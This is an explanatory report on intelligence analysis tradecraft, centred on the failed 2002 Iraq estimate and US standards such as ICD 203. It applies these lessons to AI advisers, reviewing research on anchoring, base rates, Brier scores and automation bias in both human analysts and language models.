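# Lessons from intelligence analysis tradecraft for AI-supported strategic advice

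## What analytic tradecraft is and how it came to apply to AI

Analytic tradecraft is the set of methods and standards that intelligence analysts use to turn incomplete and often unreliable information into judgments for decision-makers. It includes rules, such as how to describe a source or state uncertainty, and structured analytic techniques, which are written, step-by-step procedures for making an analyst's reasoning visible and reducing bias. Former US intelligence officers devised most of the techniques, and the US government tightened the rules after its services misjudged Iraq's weapons programs in 2002. Intelligence services are now giving some of the analyst's work to AI advisers, systems usually built on a language model that draft, test or deliver assessments and options. Like analysts, anyone who builds or buys such a system has to prevent a first guess or a comfortable agreement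 from being treated as a finding.

### How an assessment reaches a decision-maker

A counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence as delegation in *AI and expertise*, a September 2026 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Decision-makers cannot sit in on a foreign government's deliberations or inspect an enemy's missiles themselves, so they delegate both sensing and sense-making to an intelligence service. Collectors do the sensing by recruiting sources, intercepting communications and photographing missile sites.

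Analysts work out what the available information means. Suppose a minister wants to know whether a neighbor's troop movements are an exercise or the start of an attack. The analyst may have a satellite image, half of an intercepted call and a report from a human source whose motives are unknown. The analyst uses these to write a short text with the main judgment at the top. Managers edit it, colleagues in other agencies comment on it, and a briefer or a daily bulletin carries it to the minister. In the United States, the most formal product is the National Intelligence Estimate, which the National Intelligence Council drafts and the agencies negotiate line by line, recording dissents where they cannot agree. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) says the Estimate is supposed to be the intelligence community's most authoritative assessment of a subject.

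The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* notes that the alternative hypotheses an analyst considered and the source biases the analyst weighed usually don't reach the reader of the finished document. US intelligence services also say that they inform policy and do not recommend it, so an AI adviser that is asked "what should we do?" is already outside the role for which the tradecraft was written.

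Three errors recur in this work. Anchoring is staying too close to the first number or view one encounters, even when it carries little information. For example, an analyst whose file lists 200 missiles for a rival might raise the estimate only to 250 after seeing new imagery that would suggest 500 to someone who hadn't read the file. Confirmation bias is seeking or overweighting evidence for a view one already holds. An analyst who believes that a factory makes weapons might count the guards at its gate as evidence without checking whether a nearby dairy has guards too. Consensus pressure pushes members of a group to drop their doubts and agree with the majority or a superior. A junior analyst who distrusts a source might leave that doubt out of a draft after hearing four senior colleagues rely on the source.

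Expertise helps less than one would hope. In the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), a committee of behavioral and social scientists reviewed the research for the US intelligence services. The committee reported that experts beat novices when a task has well-structured cues, but not when the cues are ambiguous, as an analyst's often are. Foreign policy specialists predicted political developments little better than well-informed lay people or a simple extrapolation of recent events. Vague forecasts make the problem worse because forecasters can give themselves the benefit of the doubt afterwards.

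### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

All three errors, or very similar ones, appear in the case that most shaped current US standards. In October 2002, when war looked likely, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate prepared in about three weeks, titled *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential commission's later report, notes that the title already contained the conclusion. The agencies judged that Iraq had resumed work on nuclear weapons, could have a bomb before 2010, and possessed biological and chemical weapons. A US-led coalition invaded in March 2003. Inspectors searched the country and found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program.

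The starting assumption came from the aftermath of the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors uncovered an Iraqi nuclear effort well ahead of what Western services had believed. Iraq then obstructed inspections for years. Suspicion was reasonable, but analysts came to treat it as a fact and reason from it. When the commission published its findings in 2005, RFE/RL carried the explanation that the services had formed presumptions from what they saw in 1991 and kept working from them. Under such a presumption, missing evidence looks like successful concealment, so almost nothing Iraq did or failed to do could count against it. *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*, a Los Angeles Times report on the Senate's inquiry, described how analysts took ambiguous intercepts and satellite photographs as compelling and discarded information that did not fit.

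The biological judgment rested largely on an Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence about mobile laboratories for producing biological agents, which he turned out to have made up. The Germans passed his reports to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, whose human intelligence service distributed them without trying to establish whether he was telling the truth. The Silberman-Robb Commission called that omission a major failure of operational tradecraft. Analysts also discounted warning signs that had appeared well before the estimate, though these pointed more to unstable behavior than to lying. Serious doubts about his account arose in late 2002, but Secretary of State Colin Powell still presented the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

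Some people in the government had doubts, but these were lost in several ways. Some doubts never reached the people who needed them. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared a second source on the mobile laboratories a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody withdrew his report, and the drafters used it in October. Other doubts were recorded but carried little weight. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear program, and Energy Department specialists thought the aluminum tubes Iraq was buying were better suited to rockets than to uranium centrifuges. The public version then left out many of the qualifiers and the names of the dissenting agencies. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence also described what it called layering, in which analysts built new assessments on older ones without carrying the older uncertainty forward, so a guess could become a premise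 through repetition.

That committee reported first, in July 2004. Kerr quotes its central finding, that the main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". The committee blamed failures "particularly in analytical trade craft" (PBS, 2004), and its chairman spoke of collective groupthink. Its most relevant finding for this report was that the services already had formal mechanisms for challenging assumptions and groupthink, but the presumption about Iraq was so strong that nobody used them.

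The Silberman-Robb Commission concluded in March 2005 that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments", as quoted by the Arms Control Association. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006) compares the estimate with what investigators found in Iraq. Their findings supported neither the nuclear nor the biological judgment.

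The inquiries did not settle whether policymakers' views had influenced the analysis. The commission found no indication that the services had distorted evidence, but its mandate did not extend to how policymakers had used the intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the jump between earlier assessments and the October estimate suggests, but does not prove, undue influence from policymakers' views. The two readings are compatible, because an analyst who knows which answer is welcome may judge the evidence for it to be a little stronger without being told to, and this would leave few traces for a commission to find.

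### Heuer's argument and the reforms

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, had already published the intellectual basis for a remedy in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which drew on articles he had written for colleagues two decades earlier. He argued that people make sense of ambiguous information by fitting it into a mental model. They form these models quickly, then fit new information into them instead of revising them. Experts need mental models more than anyone, because they could not work without them. In Heuer's view, telling people about the problem does little to cure it, just as knowing how an optical illusion works does not make it disappear. He concluded that the remedy had to be procedural. Analysts should write down their assumptions and the alternatives, and break the problem into parts on paper, where others can inspect it.

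Heuer also doubted that more information would improve analysts' judgments. He described an experiment in which eight experienced horse-race handicappers predicted the results of past races with 5, 10, 20 and then 40 items of information. Their confidence rose with each addition, but their average accuracy stayed the same. This suggests that AI's main selling point, its ability to read everything, may not make its advice more accurate.

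Congress supplied the legal basis for analytic standards in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004. The act responded mainly to the attacks of September 11, 2001, but the Iraq findings were fresh when Congress passed it. It created the Director of National Intelligence, a post above the separate agencies, and required the Director to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished products are timely, objective, independent of political considerations, based on all available sources and sound in their tradecraft. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) traces the path from this law to Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), the US standards for analytic products, which the Director's office (ODNI) issued in June 2007 and replaced in January 2015.

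ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), as the directive is titled, has five standards. Four repeat the law almost word for word. Under the fifth, analysts must apply nine tradecraft standards:

| Tradecraft standard | What the analyst should do |
|---|---|
| Sources | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods, including access, motive and possible deception |
| Uncertainty | State how likely a development is, in terms from a fixed scale, and how much confidence the evidence allows |
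| Assumptions | Keep information apart from assumptions and judgments, and explain what follows if an assumption is wrong |
| Alternatives | Identify and assess plausible competing hypotheses |
| Relevance | Address what the customer needs and what the judgment implies |
| Argument | Put the main message first, reason coherently, acknowledge contrary information |
| Change | Say whether a judgment differs from earlier ones, and why |
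| Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgment possible, without dodging hard calls to avoid being wrong |
| Visuals | Use graphics where they convey the point better than text |

Most of the Iraq estimate's defects correspond to a row in this table. Curveball falls under sources, the legacy of 1991 under assumptions and alternatives, and the missing qualifiers under uncertainty. To enforce the standards, every agency reviews a selection of its products against them and reports the results each year. Analysts receive annual training and can confidentially report suspected bias or political pressure to an ombuds at ODNI.

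The directive appears to be fully in force. It is on ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*. The Federation of American Scientists' dated public archive, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, marks two other directives as withdrawn in January 2025 but not this one. ODNI has amended the directive since 2015, mostly on the ombuds and on training, but has kept the nine standards.

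ICD 203 requires analysts to use "reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias", but it does not specify which. The *Tradecraft Primer*, a short government manual from 2009, describes a dozen such techniques and sorts them into three families. Diagnostic techniques make the evidence and assumptions behind a judgment explicit. They include a check of key assumptions and Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), in which the analyst rates each item of evidence against each hypothesis in a table. Contrarian techniques challenge an established view. In devil's advocacy, a manager assigns someone to argue against the prevailing judgment. In a "what if" analysis, the team supposes that an unlikely event has happened and works out how it could have happened. Imaginative techniques widen the range of possibilities before anyone settles on one. Brainstorming is the simplest,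 and red teaming, in which a team reasons as the adversary would, is probably the best known.

The manual spread partly because it is easy to teach from. At the time, hardly anyone had measured whether the techniques improve judgment. After hearing presentations in favor of wider use, the National Research Council's committee said the services should evaluate every such method in conditions as close as possible to those in which analysts work.

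### Two yardsticks for a judgment

Reviewers who rate a product against ICD 203 find out whether the analyst followed the standards. They do not find out whether the analyst was right. For that, researchers mostly use a measure that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The Brier score takes the gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), squares it, and averages the result over many questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", so some studies print figures twice as large.)

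Because the error is squared, forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by stating the probability they believe. If an event's true chance is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The second reflects how uncertain the event is, which the forecaster cannot change. If the true chance is 80%, stating 80% gives an average score of 0.16, bluffing with 100% gives 0.20, and hedging with 50% gives 0.25.

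Two forecasters' scores can be compared fairly only if both answered the same questions, because easy questions produce good scores. A single result is also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. An agency that had given a 95% probability that Iraq possessed biological weapons would have scored 0.90 on that question, but even a sound forecaster who says 95% should be wrong one time in twenty. It takes many resolved questions to distinguish bad luck from bad calibration, which is a mismatch between stated probabilities and how often the events happen.

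Intelligence questions often take years to resolve, and some never do, but an analyst's probabilities can be checked for coherence immediately. A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. For example, the probabilities of options that exclude each other and cover every case must add up to 100%, and an attack within a month cannot be more probable than an attack within a year. An analyst who gives three rival explanations probabilities of 60%, 40% and 30% has made an error, whatever the truth turns out to be. The National Research Council's committee used the same rule to show what is lost when analysts use words instead of numbers. If two outcomes exclude each other and have probabilities of 20% and 50%, a reader can calculate that the chance of anything else happening is 30%, but not if the report says only that one is "unlikely" and the other has an "even chance".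 Coherence is only a minimum requirement, since a forecaster can be coherent and still be wrong about everything.

Both measures apply to AI systems as readily as to people. AI systems are easier to test in one respect, because an evaluator can ask them a thousand questions in an afternoon and ask each one again in different words.

### Language models in the services

A language model is a computer program that contains billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers set these numbers by having the program repeatedly predict the next fragment of text in a very large body of writing and adjusting the numbers to reduce the error. They then train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings or automatic checks of its output. When a user enters a question, the program computes which fragments are likely to come next, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. It usually picks partly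 by chance, so the same question can produce different answers. Operators can also connect the program to document stores and other software and let it work through a long task on its own, a setup the industry calls an agent. The training favors output that raters and checks approve of, which is often but not always accurate.

*The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published in *Studies in Intelligence*, objected that generative AI works best from ample and reliable sources, while any question worth an intelligence analyst's time comes with partial, ambiguous and contradictory ones. The objection still applies to today's much better models because the evidence on matters such as a closed regime's intentions has not improved.

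Intelligence services first used AI to process large volumes of text. Before the boom in generative AI, a Silicon Valley contractor used AI on unclassified data about Chinese fentanyl trafficking and found twice as many companies as human analysts working alone, according to Fortune (2024). By 2024 the CIA was using AI to sort, translate and transcribe material (Aspen Institute, 2024). Services were more cautious about using AI for judgment. A US-Australian report from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2024), a nonprofit concerned with technology and national security, found that managers of analysts doubted generative AI added much to the work of highly trained specialists, and had banned it or confined it to narrow uses such as summarizing documents.

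The CIA has since moved beyond using AI for summaries. On April 9, 2026, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had produced its first AI-generated intelligence report. He also announced AI "coworkers" in the agency's analytic platforms. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* quotes his promise that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but will draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the tools are to be built into all analytic platforms within two years. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

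It is hard to judge how much of the first report AI produced on its own. Semafor reports that no humans were involved. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* has Ellis saying only that AI generated a report, and adds that humans will stay in the process for the planned coworkers. None of the three outlets identifies the report's subject or readers, or mentions any check of its accuracy. The report is therefore evidence that the agency is willing to use AI this way, but not yet that doing so works.

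The direction has held since April. In the summer, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, reorganized its technology and acquisition offices around AI and other new technologies, according to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026). He rejected waiting for a risk-free approach, which he said "doesn't exist" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). Ellis wants several vendors, so that no single company can restrict the agency's use of AI. That is prudent, but the model behind an AI adviser may then change from one year to the next, and test results for the old model may not hold for the new one. Much less is public about allied services, though Semafor notes that Britain's MI6 was already using AI in 2024.

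The National Intelligence Council, which produces National Intelligence Estimates, is short of staff. In November 2026, Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* reported that the CIA was reluctant to lend it people, and that friction between the agency and ODNI was disrupting strategic analysis for the White House and Congress. Machine drafting will look most attractive when staff are scarce, which is also when the fewest colleagues are available to contest the draft.

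The US services have mostly extended their existing rules to AI. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, dated January 2025, has a section on unintended bias but refers the reader to ICD 203 on analytic bias. A sourcing standard covers how officers should cite AI-generated material, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI unveils new open source data, AI services guidelines*. Practitioners disagree on whether this is enough. McMahon, a serving US analyst, wants ICD 203 updated for AI. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that the services risk becoming obsolete without a new kind of tradecraft. Edmondson, a Navy analyst, worries about the opposite danger. *Judgment Under tempo* argues that digital platforms which reward speed and legibility can gradually weaken restraint and deeper understanding, and that the damage rarely shows up as an immediate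 error.

Edmondson's worry bears directly on the two main jobs that Ellis described. Comparing a draft with tradecraft standards is the safer one. A language model can plausibly flag a missing source description or an absent alternative, and a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. But a draft can pass such a check and still be wrong. In 2002, a well-formatted paragraph on mobile laboratories that described its source as an engineer with direct access might have passed. Drafting the key judgments is riskier, even with assurances about who does the thinking, because the analyst then starts from a fluently written conclusion and has to move away from it.

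## Making a first estimate without anchoring on the wrong number

Suppose a country has moved troops to its neighbor's border, and a minister in a third country wants to know why. The troops may be there to hold an exercise, to coerce the neighbor into a concession without a fight, or to attack. Before looking at any evidence about the build-up, the analyst who gets the question has probably already seen a number that could anchor the estimate.

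An analyst estimating the risk of an attack can anchor on any number they have already seen or heard. The question may contain one, as when a minister asks whether the risk is above 50% or whether it is above 5%. The last published assessment may have been 10%, for reasons nobody now remembers. A superior may have remarked that it looks like an even chance, and an AI adviser's draft may now open with 40%. Some of these numbers deserve weight, since the superior may have seen a report that the analyst has not.

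### How strongly anchors pull on people

In an experiment published in 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then what the percentage was. The median answer was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65.

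The anchor can also come from the problem itself. *Anchoring and Adjustment*, an essay on an online forum, reports a median guess of 512 among students who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and 2,250 among students who saw the same numbers in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward by far too little. Offering money for accuracy did not reduce the effect. According to *Anchoring effect*, a chapter on the standard experiment, estimates typically move toward the anchor even when people deliberately try to resist it. This supports Heuer's view that warnings alone do little.

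Kahneman and Karen Jacowitz later measured the pull. As *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* describes, they gave 156 Berkeley students 15 quantities to estimate. Some students simply estimated them, while others first said whether each quantity was more or less than a given anchor. The resulting anchoring index compares the gap between the estimates with the gap between the anchors:

index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

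The index is 0 if people ignore the anchors and 1 if their estimates end up as far apart as the anchors are. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6, according to *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025). Suppose two equally good analysts read the same reports on the border, but one has seen a draft that puts the chance of an attack at 10% and the other a draft that puts it at 50%. With an index of 0.5, their estimates would end up 20 points apart. If the true chance is 15%, an analyst whose estimate has risen to 35% because of the draft can expect a Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.13 for an estimate of 15%.

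Most of these experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, and few researchers have tested analysts. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, describes one exception from 1989. Martin Tolcott and colleagues gave pairs of Army intelligence analysts a battlefield scenario and asked which of three routes the enemy would take and how confident they were, from 0 to 100. After the analysts received further reports, their confidence tended to rise whichever route they had picked, and they gave confirming reports more weight than contradicting ones. So an analyst's own first estimate can also become an anchor. MITRE cautions that most experiments on confirmation bias gave people fewer than ten pieces of evidence, all about equally reliable, so the results may not carry over to real intelligence work.

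### Base rates and probability training

An analyst who is going to anchor on some number can at least choose an informative one, usually a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases. In the invented case, the analyst finds 40 comparable build-ups, of which 22 were exercises, 12 were coercion and 6 were attacks. The first estimate is therefore 55% for an exercise, 30% for coercion and 15% for an attack. The analyst writes these figures down before opening the file on the current build-up, and afterwards adjusts them for what is different this time.

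Choosing the cases is harder than doing the division. If the analyst decided that ten of the exercises were too small to be comparable, 30 cases would remain and the base rate for an attack would rise to 20%. The sample is also small. Even if the 40 cases were chosen at random, 6 attacks would be compatible with a long-run rate from about 7% to 29%. The analyst should therefore put the list of cases in the file with the percentages, so that a colleague can object to the list.

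People often forget the base rate when they see striking evidence. Suppose that 10% of another type of build-up end in an attack, and that a certain warning sign appears in 90% of the build-ups that do and 10% of those that don't. Someone who sees the sign may put the chance of an attack near 90%, but it is 50%, because out of 100 build-ups, the sign appears in 9 of the 10 that end in an attack and 9 of the 90 that don't. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, notes that people who neglect base rates when given percentages do better when given counts. That is a good reason to write "6 of 40" next to "15%" in an assessment.

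The best evidence that people can learn such habits comes from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community's research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The organizers randomly assigned some of them to a course of less than an hour that taught them to look for comparable cases, average several estimates, and watch for errors such as overconfidence and neglect of base rates. Chang, Chen and colleagues report in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) that over four years the training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with untrained forecasters.

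That would turn a score of 0.20 into 0.18 or 0.19, a modest gain for very little effort. The course taught several habits at once, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from base rates. The volunteers also answered questions that had clear outcomes and mostly resolved within months, so an analyst judging a regime's intentions may benefit less.

Language models handle the arithmetic well. Jhang gave problems like the one about the warning sign to six model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and their direct answers were close to correct. But these problems stated the base rate, which a minister's question does not. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested dozens of instructions on older models, using real forecasting questions. Most instructions made hardly any difference, though mentioning base rates helped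 slightly.

An AI adviser may be more useful for finding candidate cases than for calculating the base rate. It could propose 60 military build-ups with a source for each, and the analyst could remove the ones that don't belong. Someone has to check the entries, because a single exercise mislabeled as an attack changes a base rate calculated from 40 cases by 2.5 percentage points.

### Assumptions and independent estimates

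A base rate offers little protection against a wrong belief that nobody has written down. The key assumptions check, a diagnostic technique in the *Tradecraft Primer*, is meant to expose such beliefs. Analysts write down their current judgment and list everything that must be true for it to hold, including what seems too obvious to mention. For each assumption, they ask why they believe it, what could make it false, and how that would affect the judgment. They keep the assumptions that survive, attach caveats to the doubtful ones, and turn the unsupported ones into questions for intelligence collectors.

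An analyst who thinks the troops at the border are on an exercise may be assuming that this government behaves like the ones in the 40 past cases, that its army would need weeks more to prepare an attack, or that its leader weighs the likely losses from a war as the analyst does. The analyst can check the army's preparations against imagery, but may have no evidence of how the leader weighs those losses, and should then say so in the assessment.

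There is little evidence on whether the technique works. Its supporters can point to failures it might have prevented, such as the unexamined belief in 2002 that Iraq was hiding weapons, but there seems to be no published experiment on whether it makes estimates more accurate. It's probably still worth doing because it takes little time and leaves a useful record, but a completed list shouldn't count as evidence that the judgment is right.

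In the remaining procedure, each analyst writes down the probabilities and the main reason for them before the meeting, without first seeing anyone else's estimate, the last assessment or the AI adviser's draft. The team then opens all the estimates together and discusses the largest differences. Anyone who revises a number keeps the old one on file and notes why.

The experiments on anchoring support making an estimate before reading the last assessment. If neither money nor effort removes an anchor's effect, it makes more sense to delay the anchor than to warn people about it. Averaging a team's estimates also works better when they are independent. The analyst still needs to read the last assessment afterward, because it may contain real information and because ICD 203 requires analysts to explain changes from earlier judgments. The drawback is that people may defend what they have written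 down, as Tolcott's analysts did.

### Anchoring in language models

Users may include the minister's wording, the last assessment and the superior's comments in an AI adviser's prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Researchers have therefore inserted numbers into prompts to see how far the answers move.

Huang and colleagues tested 11 models for anchoring. They asked, for example, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. In other questions they mentioned an irrelevant number, such as where a slot machine had stopped, before asking how much a pelican weighs. Depending on the model, 22% to 61% of the questions showed a clear anchoring effect. A model's training data may describe the famous anchoring experiments, which could affect its answers. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) repeats the question about African countries with anchors of 10 and 65,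 but leaves it out of the overall results for this reason.

Newer models resist anchoring better on factual questions. Jhang planted numbers that were one and a half times too high or too low and described them as the output of a random-number generator. Estimates from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved only slightly, while those from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, followed the planted numbers almost completely, with an index of 0.95. The good results may not extend to forecasts, such as whether the troops will attack, because the model has no known answer to rely on instead of the anchor.

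Jhang also asked the models how likely one of two options was to be better for a person. A recommendation from an independent adviser who had reviewed that person's circumstances shifted the estimates of all six configurations by more than 5 percentage points. Some shift is reasonable, since such an adviser probably knows something relevant. But when a prompt includes a superior's comment, a model has little way to tell whether the superior has evidence for it.

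Anchoring is easier to find on questions of judgment. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models management decisions with and without an anchor. Every model's answers moved toward the anchor, on average by about a sixth of the answer scale. These models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are no longer the newest, and only five of the decisions tested anchoring. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models passed only 8% to 18% of anchoring tests, even though the scenarios made clear that the numbers were uninformative.

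When an agency uses AI to check drafts against tradecraft standards, telling the model a draft's earlier score may bias its assessment. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which eight models graded 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt also said that the text was a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models then gave the same texts lower grades. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average grade fell by 0.7 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average grade fell by 0.4 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points.

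The researchers also used data from a company where people had already established the correct labels. Showing the model a wrong earlier label prevented 48% of the corrections it would otherwise have made and turned 10% of its correct judgments into errors. An AI checker that can see the last reviewer's judgment may therefore be much less useful than an independent second opinion.

A similar problem arises when a prompt includes the last published assessment. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) had models forecast companies' earnings from their official filings. When the prompt included the consensus of professional analysts, the share of forecasts that fell within the analysts' range rose from 41% to 60%, but the forecasts became less accurate. A reviewer who takes agreement with the last assessment as a sign of quality would have preferred the less accurate forecasts.

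Starting numbers can also help. In *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025), giving a model past values largely corrected its bias in estimating how much markets would move after European Central Bank press conferences. The benefit depends on whether the number carries information, which the model may not be able to detect. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that adding recent news to forecasting questions sometimes made models' answers worse, in part because the models anchored on rumors.

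Researchers have tried several remedies, mostly with disappointing results:

| Remedy | Tested by | Effect on anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to think carefully | Huang and colleagues, two small models | Share of anchored questions rose slightly, from 35% to 37% and from 40% to 43% |
| Having the model set its own standard for a good answer first | Huang and colleagues, the same two models | Share fell from 35% to 25% in one and stayed at about 40% in the other |
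| Telling the model to disregard the earlier score | Kapetanovic and colleagues, one model and task | No reduction, though a warning did help accuracy on the company data |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Kapetanovic and colleagues, one model and task | No reduction |
| Longer reasoning | Kraishan, four reasoning models | No reliable reduction |
| Restating every number in the prompt before answering | Kraishan, seven models | Slight reduction, possibly due to chance |
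| Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one | Jhang, six configurations | Index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b |

On current evidence, more reasoning time is not a remedy for anchoring. The reasoning models in Huang and colleagues' comparison showed the least anchoring, which seems to conflict with Kraishan's results, but they also differed from the other models in size and training. Kraishan's study is a better test of reasoning itself because it compared reasoning models with closely related models, or with the same model with reasoning turned off.

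Removing the anchor is more promising. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) argues that a model's first answer anchors everything that follows in the same conversation, and proposes having a fresh session review the finished text without the earlier conversation or any sign of who wrote it. Kapetanovic and colleagues' results support the idea indirectly, since their models' grades were not pulled toward an earlier score when the prompt omitted it. An AI adviser could make its first estimate in a session that contains the evidence and the list of past cases, but not the last assessment or anyone's opinion. A second session could then compare that estimate with the last assessment and explain the difference.

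Whoever runs such a system should repeat the anchoring tests after each change of model. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, traced anchoring inside small Qwen and Llama models. Their results suggest that further training after the base model is complete changes which internal pathways carry the effect.

### Who should answer first

An AI adviser's answer is itself an anchor for the people who read it. Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its reliability justifies, and algorithm aversion is rejecting its advice when the advice deserves trust. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the Patriot missile's automated systems and crews' habit of deferring to them contributed to three deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin,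 2026) describes the opposite mistake in 1988, when the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian but the crew rejected this and shot the plane down.

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on this in a national security setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants looked at ten partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received advice from a source described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep their answer or switch.

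People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched after AI advice an estimated 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with a little more and fell to 16% for those with the most. The authors suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about a technology. Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. People who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for people with a perfect practice score. Some of the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake.

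Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier sample. On the easier rounds, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the estimated rates are 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for well-tested advisers as for those still in testing, while the public switched at nearly the same rate for both. Training may explain the difference, but cadets differ from other students in many ways and the public had taken part three years earlier, so the experiment cannot prove it. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military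 today.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is probably too high, because the totals behind it (1,592 trials for the public and 516 for the cadets) are close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, not just those where the AI disagreed with the participant. Many of the apparent rejections may have come from people who already had the right answer and kept it.

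Everyone in these experiments answered before seeing the advice, so we cannot tell from them whether answering first helps. There are many other ways to divide the work, and in *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) found 17 roles for people and language models in 113 papers on decision-making. For an AI adviser, the most important choice is whether the person answers first, the AI answers first, or the AI only asks questions.

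Fogliato and colleagues compared the first two in *Who Goes First?* (2022), with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Radiologists who had to record a provisional finding before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first did not take them longer, but they found the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. So the person-first design reduces overreliance partly by reducing reliance in general. Whether it improves accuracy depends on how often the AI is right when it and the person disagree.

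In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs that slow people down: having them decide before they see the AI's suggestion, making them wait for it, and showing it only on request. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's recommendation and an explanation straight away. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so an agency that chooses software by user satisfaction may end up with the version that anchors its analysts most.

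In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry and colleagues tested the questions-only approach by asking 204 people to judge whether short arguments were logically sound. People spotted flawed arguments more accurately when the AI turned its explanation into a question than when it told them what was wrong. A question contains no estimate to copy, but it can still steer the answer, as the minister's "above 50%?" does. Judging a short argument is much easier than judging a government's intentions, and nobody seems to have compared all three designs on a realistic intelligence problem.

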